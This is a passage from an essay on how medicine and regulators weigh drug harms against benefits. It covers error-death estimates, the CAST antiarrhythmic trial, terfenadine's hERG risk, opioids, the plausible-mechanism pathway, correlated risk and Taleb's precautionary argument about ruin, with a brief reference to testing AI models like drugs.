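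Two of the four patients died of infections after chemotherapy destroyed their white blood cells. The other two bled to death, one on aspirin and one on the blood thinner edoxaban. Doctors had known about these dangers for years. In 86% of the patients with reactions, the drug's expected effect was too strong, and the reviewers thought about 40% of the reactions were avoidable or possibly avoidable.

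Routine hospital records miss most of these cases. *Trends in hospital admissions for adverse drug reactions in England* (Patel, Bell and colleagues, 2007) found drug reactions recorded in only 0.50% of hospital episodes between 1998 and 2005. Those episodes include many kinds of patient whom Pirmohamed's team did not study, but that is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

### How five deaths became 220,000

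The most famous estimate of deaths from error appeared in 1999, when the US Institute of Medicine put the toll at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. It extrapolated from two studies of hospital records, one from New York and one from Utah and Colorado. The New York figures produce the higher number:

33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an adverse event × 13.6% of those fatal × 58% preventable ≈ 98,000

*How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) checked the sources and found good support for the rate of adverse events, but less for the claim that about half were preventable. The calculation also assumes that fatal events are as preventable as the rest, although the patients who die are often the sickest. The estimate depends heavily on the preventable share. Lucian Leape, one of the New York investigators, argued in 1993 that 78% of an estimated 180,000 iatrogenic deaths were preventable, rather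 than 51%. That would raise the number of preventable deaths from about 92,000 to 140,000.

In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) estimated that errors in medical care cause 251,454 deaths a year in the US and called error the third leading cause of death. They applied death rates from four earlier reports to the 35.4 million hospital admissions of 2013, and did no new review of patients.

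One of those reports came from the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department. Doctors reviewed the care of 780 patients on Medicare, the insurance programme for older and disabled people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Medical care had contributed to the deaths of 12 of them, or 1.5%. Across all Medicare patients, that would be about 15,000 deaths in the month, or 180,000 a year. With only 12 deaths in the sample, chance alone gives the yearly total a 95% range of roughly 90,000 to 315,000.

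Makary and Daniel describe the 180,000 as deaths due to error, although the reviewers judged only 44% of the harm preventable. Their own calculation does count only 44% of the deaths as preventable, and it treats the sample as 838 admissions. Twelve deaths among 838 admissions is 1.4%, and 44% of that is about 0.62%, or roughly five preventable deaths. Applying 0.62% to all American admissions gives 219,579 deaths. The table shows the same calculation for the three small samples they used.

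| Sample | Admissions | Deaths linked to care | Judged preventable | US deaths a year | Effect of one more preventable death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General | 838 | 12 | 44% | 219,579 | +42,000 |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 | 9 | 100% | 400,201 | +45,000 |
| Landrigan and colleagues | 2,341 | 14 | 63% | 134,581 | +15,000 |

According to Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths*, Classen's team reported eight deaths, slightly different from the number used for the second total, and correcting this error would lower that total by about 45,000 deaths.

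The fourth report, by the ratings company HealthGrades, covered 37 million Medicare admissions. The final rate, 0.71%, equals the simple average of the four rates, which would give 795 admissions as much weight as 37 million. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2017) criticises this way of combining earlier studies. Medicare patients are also older and sicker than many other hospital patients, such as women giving birth, so their death rate should not apply to everyone.

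Science-Based Medicine points out that only about 715,000 Americans die in hospital each year. If Makary and Daniel were right, preventable errors would cause more than a third of those deaths.

### Reviewing the deaths themselves

Researchers can avoid much of this extrapolation by starting with patients who died. Hogan and colleagues asked experienced doctors to read the records of 1,000 adults who died in ten English hospitals in 2009. Problems in care had contributed to 131 of the deaths, and the doctors thought 52 of the 1,000 deaths (5.2%) were more likely than not preventable. This implies 11,859 preventable deaths a year in England. Each death in the sample represents about 230 in the country, while each admission in the Inspector General's sample represents 42,000.

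The most common problems were poor monitoring, such as failing to act on a test result, and wrong or late diagnoses. About 60% of the patients whose deaths were preventable probably had less than a year to live. Their deaths still matter, but they differ from the death of a healthy person after a routine operation.

*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight such studies covering 12,503 deaths and found that 3.1% were preventable. That would be about 22,165 preventable deaths a year in the US, including at most 7,150 among patients who could have expected to live more than three months.

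These lower figures are more believable because the reviewers looked directly at whether each death was preventable. The figures are still uncertain, because none of the eight studies was American and reviewers often disagree about the same patient. Reviewers may blame a doctor because they know how the case ended, or miss an error that nobody wrote down. According to ENTtoday, staff had reported only two of the 12 deaths in the Inspector General's sample as errors. The reviews also leave out people who die at home, so they are a poor measure of the total harm from prescription drugs.

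The World Health Organization reported in a September 2023 fact sheet that care harms about one patient in ten, that more than half of this harm is preventable, and that unsafe care causes more than 3 million deaths a year worldwide. The death toll is an extrapolation, since most countries don't count these deaths.

### Why patients and regulators accept the harm

Even the lowest of these estimates is large enough that it would be a scandal in most industries. Calling a drug "acceptably safe" means that it will keep injuring and killing some patients, and that regulators judge its benefits to be worth that harm.

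The main justification is that the people at risk are usually those who stand to benefit. Chemotherapy killed two of the Liverpool patients, but untreated cancer kills too, and the safest drug available may still be dangerous. Patients can also refuse a treatment, if someone has told them its risks. Because most deaths come one at a time, doctors can change how they use a drug or stop using it, but this would not help if a vast number of people died at once.

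Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS), shows how regulators weigh a fatal reaction against a benefit. In MS, immune cells attack the brain and spinal cord, and natalizumab keeps many of these cells out. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but three months later its makers suspended sales because patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. In most carriers, immune cells keep the virus that causes PML from doing harm.

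In one trial, 627 patients took natalizumab and 315 took a placebo. Over two years, 17% of those on the drug had a lasting increase in disability, against 29% on placebo. Researchers then examined 3,116 patients who had taken natalizumab in trials, for 18 months on average, and found three cases of PML, two of them fatal. For every 1,000 people treated, the drug would therefore spare about 120 a lasting increase in disability and give about one PML.

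With only three cases, the true rate of PML could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. At the central estimate, it would make sense for a patient to refuse the drug if they thought PML was more than 120 times as bad as a lasting increase in disability. At the highest rate, the threshold would be about 43 times. These figures come from the trials, but trials can't measure how bad PML would be for a patient compared with losing the ability to walk.

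Many patients asked the FDA to bring natalizumab back, and it returned in June 2006. Doctors had to enrol every patient in a monitoring programme, and the FDA advised against combining natalizumab with other drugs that weaken the immune system. Researchers later learned that the risk rises after about two years of treatment and is very low in people without antibodies to the virus. Since 2012 a blood test for these antibodies has helped doctors decide who should take the drug. Some patients still die of PML, but doctors can now offer other treatments to many of the patients at highest risk.

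### The opioid epidemic

Opioids are much harder to defend. In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone that Purdue Pharma sold for pain. The main trial in patients with arthritis lasted two weeks, although many people would take the drug for years. The label suggested that slow absorption would make the tablets less attractive to abuse, but Purdue had no study showing this. Users soon found that they could crush a tablet and get the whole dose at once.

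The FDA removed the claim in 2001 and strengthened the warnings. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. American doctors nevertheless wrote more opioid prescriptions each year until 2012, when they wrote about 255 million. Overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017.

Many of the people harmed had never been patients. About half of those who misused prescription painkillers got them from a friend or relative, so one person's prescription could lead to another's addiction. A patient can't consent on behalf of a teenager who finds the tablets in a cupboard. A trial that follows only its participants would also not detect this harm, however large.

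Correcting the mistake caused further harm. Restricting a drug does not end an addiction to it, and some users switched to heroin after Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010. Illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, later replaced much of the heroin. Some patients also suffered withdrawal or severe pain when doctors cut their doses too quickly. The CDC counts roughly 806,000 opioid overdose deaths from 1999 to 2023. Approved medicines did not cause all of these deaths, since many of the people died from illegal drugs and some had never taken a prescribed opioid.

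The benefits were also smaller than doctors had assumed. In a trial published in 2018, researchers gave 240 people with lasting back, hip or knee pain either opioids or other painkillers for a year. The opioid group functioned no better and had slightly more pain. By then doctors had been prescribing opioids for long-term pain for two decades. In July 2025 the FDA ordered stronger warnings about long-term use. Opioids remain valuable after surgery and for people dying of cancer.

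### Does medicine tolerate too much?

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks these failures reflect a wider problem. In *Medical Nihilism* (2018) he argues that we should have little confidence in most medical treatments, even when trials favour them. He bases this on Bayes' theorem:

P(works | evidence) = P(evidence | works) × P(works) ÷ P(evidence)

P(works) is the chance that a treatment works, judged before the trial. Stegenga thinks it is low, because most treatments that researchers try turn out to do little. P(evidence) is the chance of getting favourable results whether or not the treatment works. He thinks it is high, since companies can choose what to measure and which trials to publish. Both lower the final probability that the treatment works. He adds that trials are poor at finding harm, so regulators overestimate the benefits of drugs and underestimate their dangers. He recommends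 "gentle medicine", in which doctors intervene less often.

The unpublished trials of reboxetine, which showed no benefit, support Stegenga's case for low confidence in the average treatment. So do the roughly 1,050 ineffective products that the FDA found after 1962. But he accepts that some treatments, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, work extremely well, so a doctor can't use low confidence in the average treatment to decide how much to trust a particular one.

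The size of the benefit also matters. Suppose a drug seems to help ten people in 1,000 and seriously harm five. If the trials made the benefit look twice as large as it was and the harm half as large, the drug would really help five and seriously harm ten. With the same correction, natalizumab would spare 60 people a lasting increase in disability for every two who developed PML, and many patients would still take it. Stegenga's argument is therefore strongest against drugs with small benefits, especially when people who are not very ill take them for years.

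## How much mechanistic knowledge medicine relies on

London's case for testing AI models the way medicine tests drugs assumes that medicine relies little on understanding how treatments work. Ratti and Zuchowski quote his description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", meaning that doctors know which treatments go with which results but often can't explain why. This is a fair description of how doctors find out whether a drug helps, but it fits drug safety work less well, because drug companies routinely use known mechanisms of harm to decide which compounds to drop and what to test for.

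### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and a badly timed one can set off a fatal rhythm. In the 1980s cardiologists therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 to test whether suppressing them saved lives.

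Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those who responded. The drugs had therefore already had the effect the theory required in everyone who was randomised. The researchers assigned 432 patients to encainide and 425 to its placebo, and 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo. The table shows the deaths over an average of ten months, as reported in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

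| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for those would have had no warning. In their final report the investigators still could not explain the extra deaths.

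### Why trials rank above theory

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, ranks research methods by how well they guard against bias. Randomised trials and reviews of them rank highest, and laboratory research, theory and expert opinion rank near the bottom. According to *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, researchers in this system use mechanistic evidence informally, when they develop drugs and design trials.

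The philosopher Jeremy Howick defended the ranking in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). He describes mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from what a treatment does in the body to an outcome that patients care about. The chain fails if any inference is wrong, so five independent inferences that are each 90% certain are together only 59% certain. Before CAST, cardiologists knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but their evidence linking extra beats to death was only a correlation.

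Even a sound mechanistic chain may not predict whether patients will be better off, because a drug may also act on the body in ways nobody has traced. Howick would still count mechanistic reasoning as evidence if the chain has no gaps and takes the body's complexity into account, but many proposed mechanisms fail that test.

### How companies find drugs

Most drug companies now choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and test compounds against it. The older method, phenotypic screening, is to give compounds to cells or animals and see whether anything useful happens. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and found that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. The paper adds that even these drugs owe part of their benefit to acting on targets other than the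 chosen one.

Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann found nearly the opposite in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, where they classed 78 of 113 drugs (69%) as target-based. They counted only the first drug of each new kind that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2013, and they included biological products such as antibodies, which researchers usually design for a particular target. Sadri's percentage covers only small molecules, and his sample includes drugs developed long before chemists could test a compound against an isolated protein.

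The classification is also debatable. A chemist who modifies an existing beta blocker relies on what pharmacologists know about its receptor, whatever kind of test led to the original drug. Sadri's figure is therefore good evidence that companies have often found drugs without first choosing a target, but it probably understates how much they knew about mechanisms. It also covers only discovery, and a company that finds a drug by luck still has to study how the body removes it and how it might do harm.

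### Terfenadine and the hERG channel

Terfenadine, a hay fever drug that the FDA approved in 1985, was popular because it didn't make people drowsy. Before terfenadine reaches the rest of the body, the liver enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts nearly all of it into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy.

In 1990 doctors described a 39-year-old woman taking the antihistamine terfenadine who had fainted after she also started taking ketoconazole, an antifungal drug. She had torsades de pointes, a fast abnormal heart rhythm that can kill. Ketoconazole blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down terfenadine in the liver. Suppose the liver normally breaks down 99% of a dose, so 1% gets through unchanged. If ketoconazole cut that to 90%, 10% would get through, ten times as much terfenadine from the same tablet.

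Unchanged terfenadine blocks the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they reset between beats. The cells then take longer to reset, which lengthens the QT interval on a heart tracing and can lead to torsades. Fexofenadine barely affects the channel.

In 1993 Peter Honig and colleagues reported giving terfenadine and ketoconazole together to six healthy volunteers. All six had measurable amounts of unchanged terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval. Six people were enough because the researchers knew what to measure. If the combination caused the arrhythmia torsades de pointes in one person in 10,000, a trial that waited for a case would have needed about 30,000 people, by the rule of three.

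The FDA had put a boxed warning about such combinations on terfenadine's label in 1992, but some doctors kept prescribing them. Understanding the harm led to a replacement, fexofenadine, that kept the benefit. The manufacturer began selling fexofenadine as a drug in its own right in 1996 and withdrew terfenadine from the US in 1998.

Companies now check every new compound for this danger. They sometimes continue with a drug that blocks the hERG channel if the blocking concentration is far above the level in patients' blood, by a common rule of thumb at least 30 times that level. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) therefore slightly overstate the practice in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* when they write that a company drops a drug that blocks the channel. The test can also mislead. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the channel but rarely causes torsades, probably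 because it also blocks calcium channels.

Companies also find out which liver enzymes break down a new drug and which it blocks. They can then test the drug with one strong blocker of the relevant enzyme and predict the effects of many other drugs that block it, without testing every pair. Knowing which enzyme is involved can also help doctors identify people who may need a lower dose because they inherited a slow version of it.

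Chemists look for dangerous structures too. Some chemical groups damage DNA, either directly or after the liver processes them. For trace impurities in a drug, an international guideline accepts two computer predictions based on chemical structure, one using experts' rules and the other using statistics. If neither predicts DNA damage, the company normally doesn't have to test the impurity for it in a laboratory, because knowledge about a class of chemicals replaces a test of the particular one.

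These checks find only the kinds of harm that scientists already know about. Aronson and colleagues point out that most adverse reactions involve a different target from the one that produces the benefit, as happened with BIA 10-2474. Bleeding on warfarin is an exception, because it comes from too much of the intended effect. According to *E-Synthesis*, researchers usually learn piece by piece how a drug causes harm, and rarely know every step. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* adds that there is usually little or no mechanistic evidence about a treatment's side effects. A company that had run all these checks on fialuridine could still have missed the damage to mitochondria.

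### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that, to establish that one thing causes another, scientists normally need both statistical evidence that the first makes a difference to the second and evidence that some mechanism connects them. A correlation may come from a third factor that affects both, and a mechanism may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by another. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), cardiologists had evidence of a mechanism but no good evidence that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths.

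The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but scientists don't have to know its details. Aronson and colleagues, who include Williamson, accept that a large and perfectly conducted trial would provide strong evidence that a mechanism exists, because it would rule out chance, bias and confounding. Doctors can therefore conclude that lithium prevents relapses without knowing how it does so. Real trials have flaws, though, which makes independent evidence about the mechanism more important.

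Supporters of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because his explanation didn't fit the accepted theories of disease. This supports the claim that scientists want a mechanism before they accept a cause. It also shows how much harm waiting for one can do, since washing hands took little effort and women were dying in the meantime.

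Aronson and colleagues use quetiapine to show how knowledge of mechanisms can change how a trial is interpreted. Quetiapine is an antipsychotic that also lowered patients' scores on a standard depression scale. The scale includes a question about sleep, and in two trials that reported each question separately, quetiapine had by far its largest effect on that question. It made 25% to 40% of patients sleepy or sedated, compared with 6% on placebo, and scores improved within a week, which is unusually fast for an antidepressant. Part of the fall in scores may therefore have come from sedation.

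At drug approval meetings, committee members receive a detailed analysis of the trials in advance, while mechanisms tend to come up in the experts' remarks on the day. Aronson and colleagues also want a written assessment of the proposed mechanism and its weak points. This would make bad assumptions easier to challenge but wouldn't necessarily correct them, since an assessment written before CAST would probably have favoured encainide.

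### When a trial is impossible

Mechanistic evidence carries more weight when a disease is too rare for a trial. Cystic fibrosis results from faults in a single gene, whose protein helps move salt and water in and out of cells. More than a thousand mutations can damage this gene, and some affect only a handful of people. In May 2017 the FDA extended the licence for the drug ivacaftor from 10 mutations to 33, largely because laboratory cells carrying the additional mutations worked better with the drug. The FDA could rely on those results because earlier trials had shown that ivacaftor helped patients with other mutations.

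A baby known as KJ was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which keeps the liver from properly disposing of ammonia, a substance toxic to the brain. Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment to correct his particular mutation. His condition had put him on the list for a liver transplant. OTS's *FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared the experiment after a one-week review. *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record* lists doses given to him at about seven and eight months of age.

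KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they had no direct measure of how many cells they had corrected.

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary used his case to propose a "plausible mechanism pathway" for treatments made for one or a few patients. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft issued in February, asks developers to do the following:

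- identify the abnormality that causes the disease
- aim the treatment at that abnormality or a closely related step
- know how the disease progresses without treatment
- confirm that the treatment reached its target
- show that patients improve

Developers can compare patients' condition before and after treatment if neither the disease's natural fluctuations nor another treatment could reasonably explain the improvement. The FDA expects to approve such treatments based on one small trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include data on the mechanism. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) stresses that the draft creates no new legal standard, despite the word "pathway".

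For later patients, knowledge of the mechanism may replace a trial. A gene editor contains a guide, a short piece of RNA that leads it to the right stretch of DNA. Developers can change the guide to suit a different mutation. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, argued in 2024 for a simpler way to approve the modified editors. The human genome has three billion letters, and BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* quotes him as saying, "I don’t think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year".

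The FDA issued draft guidance on individualized gene therapies on 27 October 2026. As Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains, a company would agree on limits within which its product may vary. It could then usually add a new version using laboratory data alone, if laboratory results reliably predict how patients will do. If they don't, the FDA would expect data from patients.

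This reasoning is safer than the reasoning behind encainide because it has fewer steps. Doctors know that the faulty gene causes the disease, and the treatment corrects the fault. But a gene editor can also change DNA in the wrong place, and a small trial can easily miss unexpected harm. Even the benefit can be hard to judge in a single patient, as *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* notes of milasen, a drug made for one child with a rare brain disease.

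Advocates for patients with rare diseases welcomed the proposal, but BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) reports complaints that it lacked detail. About a week after the announcement, an FDA official said the agency was still working out the details (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA official*).

In a comment to the FDA that appears in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the approach for extremely rare conditions but object that the FDA announced it in a journal article, contrary to its own rules on issuing guidance. They also worry about its scope, since Prasad and Makary suggested that it could extend to common diseases, and another senior official later said the FDA would not limit it to the rarest ones. The objection about scope is the most serious,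 because researchers can usually run a trial in a common disease, and CAST shows the danger of relying on a plausible mechanism instead.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A trial measures the net effect of everything a drug does, including effects that nobody has thought of. Researchers can't get this from knowledge of mechanisms, but they can use that knowledge to decide which harms to look for and to judge whether a result is likely to hold for other patients. Doctors who know how anaesthetics stop breathing know what to monitor, and an estimate of how many receptors TGN1412 would occupy would have shown that the first dose was too high.

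Knowing how the body removes a drug can help doctors treat patients unlike those in its trials. Doctors usually dose enoxaparin, which prevents clots, by total body weight, although how fast the body removes it depends more on lean weight, which excludes fat. The difference hardly matters in the fairly lean people who often enter trials, but an obese patient on the same dose per kilogram may get too much and bleed. Doctors can foresee this risk even if the trials included few obese patients.

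Predictions of benefit still need testing. Dalcetrapib, like torcetrapib, raises "good" cholesterol, but in a trial of 15,871 patients it did not prevent heart attacks or strokes. When researchers then examined the patients' genes, dalcetrapib seemed to cut these events by 39% among patients with one version of a particular gene and to raise them by 27% among those with another. To test this, researchers ran another trial in about 6,100 patients with the favourable version. They reported in 2022 that 9.5% of patients on dalcetrapib had a heart attack, a stroke or another event the trial counted, compared with 10.6% on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

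## Why harm must be bounded, independent and detectable

The researchers who retested dalcetrapib could risk being wrong. If the drug had caused heart attacks, only the patients who took it would have been at risk, and one patient's heart attack would not have set off another's. The researchers were also counting heart attacks in both groups, so they would have noticed an increase.

Medicine relies on harm being bounded, independent and detectable whenever it learns about a drug by letting some patients come to harm. Harm is bounded if it has a known upper limit per exposure, such as one patient's death. It is independent if harm to one person does not make harm to others more likely. It is detectable if someone can notice it and trace it to its cause early enough to prevent further cases. Most drugs nearly meet all three conditions, but regulators have had to find other ways to control the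 few medical products that do not.

### The toll before a drug is withdrawn

The number of people a drug harms before it leaves the market is roughly

cases before withdrawal = people exposed per month × months to detection × excess risk

Suppose 100,000 people start a drug each month, it seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of them, and regulators take a year to notice the harm and withdraw the drug. By then it has seriously harmed 100,000 × 12 × 1/2,000, or 600 people.

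That is a lot of people, but each factor has a limit. The company can make only so many tablets, monitoring gives regulators a chance to detect the harm, and the trials put an upper limit on the excess risk. If 3,000 people took the drug in trials without a case, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000, so the drug would probably harm no more than 1,200 people in that first year. If regulators took two years instead of one, the toll would double.

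Delay does far more damage when harm spreads. If a contaminated product infects one person and the number of people infected doubles every month, there will be 4,096 cases after a year and nearly 17 million after two. Withdrawing the product would not help much by then, because patients would be catching the infection from each other.

### How correlation shrinks a trial

The rule of three assumes that patients are independent. Statisticians measure how far they are from independent with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one patient's outcome tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone must have the same outcome. If single outcomes have a variance of s², the average of n outcomes has a variance of

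(s² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent outcomes has a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

So n correlated patients provide about as much information as m independent ones. With 3,000 patients and a correlation of only 0.01, m is about 97. The table shows m for trials of different sizes and, in brackets, the upper bound on the rate of a harm that nobody in the trial suffered.

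| Patients in the trial | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 (0.1%) | 750 (0.4%) | 97 (3.1%) |
| 30,000 | 30,000 (0.01%) | 968 (0.31%) | 100 (3.0%) |
| 300,000 | 300,000 (0.001%) | 997 (0.30%) | 100 (3.0%) |

The effective number of independent patients, m, cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between patients' outcomes, however many patients enrol. At a correlation of 0.01, a trial of 300,000 people is therefore hardly better than one of 3,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula describes averages and the true bound for a rare harm depends on how the cases cluster.

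Manufacturing faults are the clearest example. Suppose one in 100 batches of a vaccine is contaminated, and a trial uses three batches. There is a 97% chance that all three are clean, whether each batch goes to ten children or 10,000, so the trial's sample size for contamination is three.

A trial may also leave out whatever triggers the harm. If a trial of terfenadine had enrolled a million people but excluded everyone whose liver could not break the drug down, doctors would have learned almost nothing from it about the danger. Researchers can find such a trigger only by including it in a trial, perhaps by luck, or by learning enough about the drug to look for it.

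### One loss that ends the series

Suppose ten million people take a drug, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it. About 1,000 will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. A regulator can decide whether the drug's benefits are worth that many deaths.

Now suppose a different product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all ten million users together, and otherwise harms nobody. Each user faces the same risk as before, and the average toll is still 1,000. But the actual toll will be either zero or ten million, and a trial can't distinguish this product from a harmless one unless the disaster happens during the trial. Here r is 1, so m is 1 however many people take part.

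If the product could end civilisation, each trial would need a whole world. Showing by trial alone that the chance of that outcome is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. There is only one world to test, and a failure would end both civilisation and the experiment.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their argument for precaution on this difference. They borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses some money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it can't leave.

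Anyone who keeps accepting the same small risk of ruin is eventually ruined, even though each step may look reasonable. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving it n times is 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 90% after 1,000 times, 37% after 10,000 and 5% after 30,000.

Taleb and colleagues then argue that weighing harms against benefits fails here. They measure harm by how much it destroys and for how long, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Waiting for evidence doesn't help either, because the first clear evidence would come only once the ruin had happened. They conclude that if an action might cause harm of this kind, its supporters should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

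This rule applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues class thalidomide and rofecoxib as local disasters, and they exempt vaccination and small-scale nuclear power. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and which farmers grow over huge areas.

Many critics object that such a rule would forbid too much, because nothing is perfectly safe. Taleb and colleagues reply that someone who crosses the road carelessly may die, but won't cause everyone else to die. This reply is less convincing for crops than for roads, because people disagree about whether crops could cause ruin at all. As Daily Maverick (2019) points out, the case depends on whether the fear of ruin is justified. Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that regulators should ask how much riskier modified crops are than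 other ways of producing food, which also carry risks. Taleb and colleagues answer that farmers tested traditional crops locally over many generations, so mistakes had time to die out before they spread.

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a deeper problem in 2002, in a passage that Zhao quotes in a student essay. Manson argued that the possibility of catastrophe can't compel us to adopt a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't also lead to catastrophe. Someone could argue, for example, that banning genetically modified crops might lead to famine, war and eventually ruin. If both choices have a tiny chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way, so comparing expected losses doesn't help us choose.

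The trouble comes from treating the loss as infinite, which makes a one in a trillion chance of ruin as bad as a one in ten chance. If we instead count the end of civilisation as eight billion deaths, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is equivalent to 800,000 deaths, which would outweigh the benefits of almost any product, while a 1 in 100 billion chance is equivalent to less than one. Counting future generations would raise both figures enormously, but the size of the probability would still matter. The argument from repetition also assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If people learn from experience and the risk halves at every step, the total cannot exceed twice the risk of the first step.

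These objections don't change the point about evidence. Whether the loss is infinite or merely huge, nobody can estimate its probability by trying the product and counting failures. The estimate has to come from knowing how the product works and how harm from it could spread, knowledge that medicine can often do without.

### Noticing harm in time

A bounded and independent harm can still do great damage if nobody notices it. In the earlier example, 600 people came to harm because regulators took a year to act. If the same harm took five years to appear, six million people would have started the drug before the first patient fell ill, and 3,000 of them would eventually be harmed even if regulators withdrew it that day.

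As with rofecoxib, the extra cases of an illness that a drug causes can be lost among the usual ones. If a region normally has B cases in a month, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about the square root of B. In a region that usually has four cases, nine would be suspicious. In a country that usually has 10,000, a drug could cause another 100 every month without anyone being able to tell from the total.

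Someone must then connect the harm to the product. This was hard with fialuridine, and it is harder when the victim never took the drug, as with many people harmed by the opioid epidemic.

Knowing what causes a harm is little use without the power to stop it. The FDA could seize the poisonous elixir in 1937 only because it was misnamed. Stopping the product does not always stop the harm, either. By the time doctors learned that DES caused cancer, the daughters who would develop it had already been exposed in the womb.

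### Cutter's polio vaccine, 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was made of poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. A large field trial in 1954 found it safe and effective, but the trial used none of the vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories. When the vaccine went on general sale in April 1955, some of Cutter's batches contained live virus.

About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Some 120,000 doses were contaminated, and most went to young schoolchildren. The children then exposed about 100,000 people in their households. In all, 164 people were severely paralysed and ten died. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the number of people permanently disabled at 200.

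The harm spread beyond the people who had the injection, and the cases were not independent, but the harm was unusually easy to detect. Paralysis began four to ten days after the injection, typically in the injected arm, which is less common in ordinary polio. The cases also came early in the year for polio. Idaho usually had about 11 cases between April and June, but in 1955 it had 88, and investigators attributed 84 of them to the vaccine. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, about two weeks after sales began, and cases fell sharply by June. Many older people were already immune to polio, which probably helped contain the outbreak.

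The contaminated batches had passed the required safety tests. Testing the finished product protects poorly against rare contamination. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a laboratory that tests 30 doses has a 3% chance of finding any. For a 95% chance, it must test about 3,000 doses, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

A manufacturer can rely on smaller samples if it knows its process kills the virus. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, Treanor (2006) notes that the manufacturers did not completely understand their process. Clumps of material could shield some of the virus from the formaldehyde. US officials soon required manufacturers to add a filtering step to remove such clumps, and to test larger samples.

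Batch control remains the normal safeguard for vaccines. Manufacturers test each batch, and regulators such as the FDA can ask for samples and hold a batch back until they clear it. These checks confirm that later doses are the same vaccine, since a trial shows only what a properly made vaccine does.

### HIV in clotting factors

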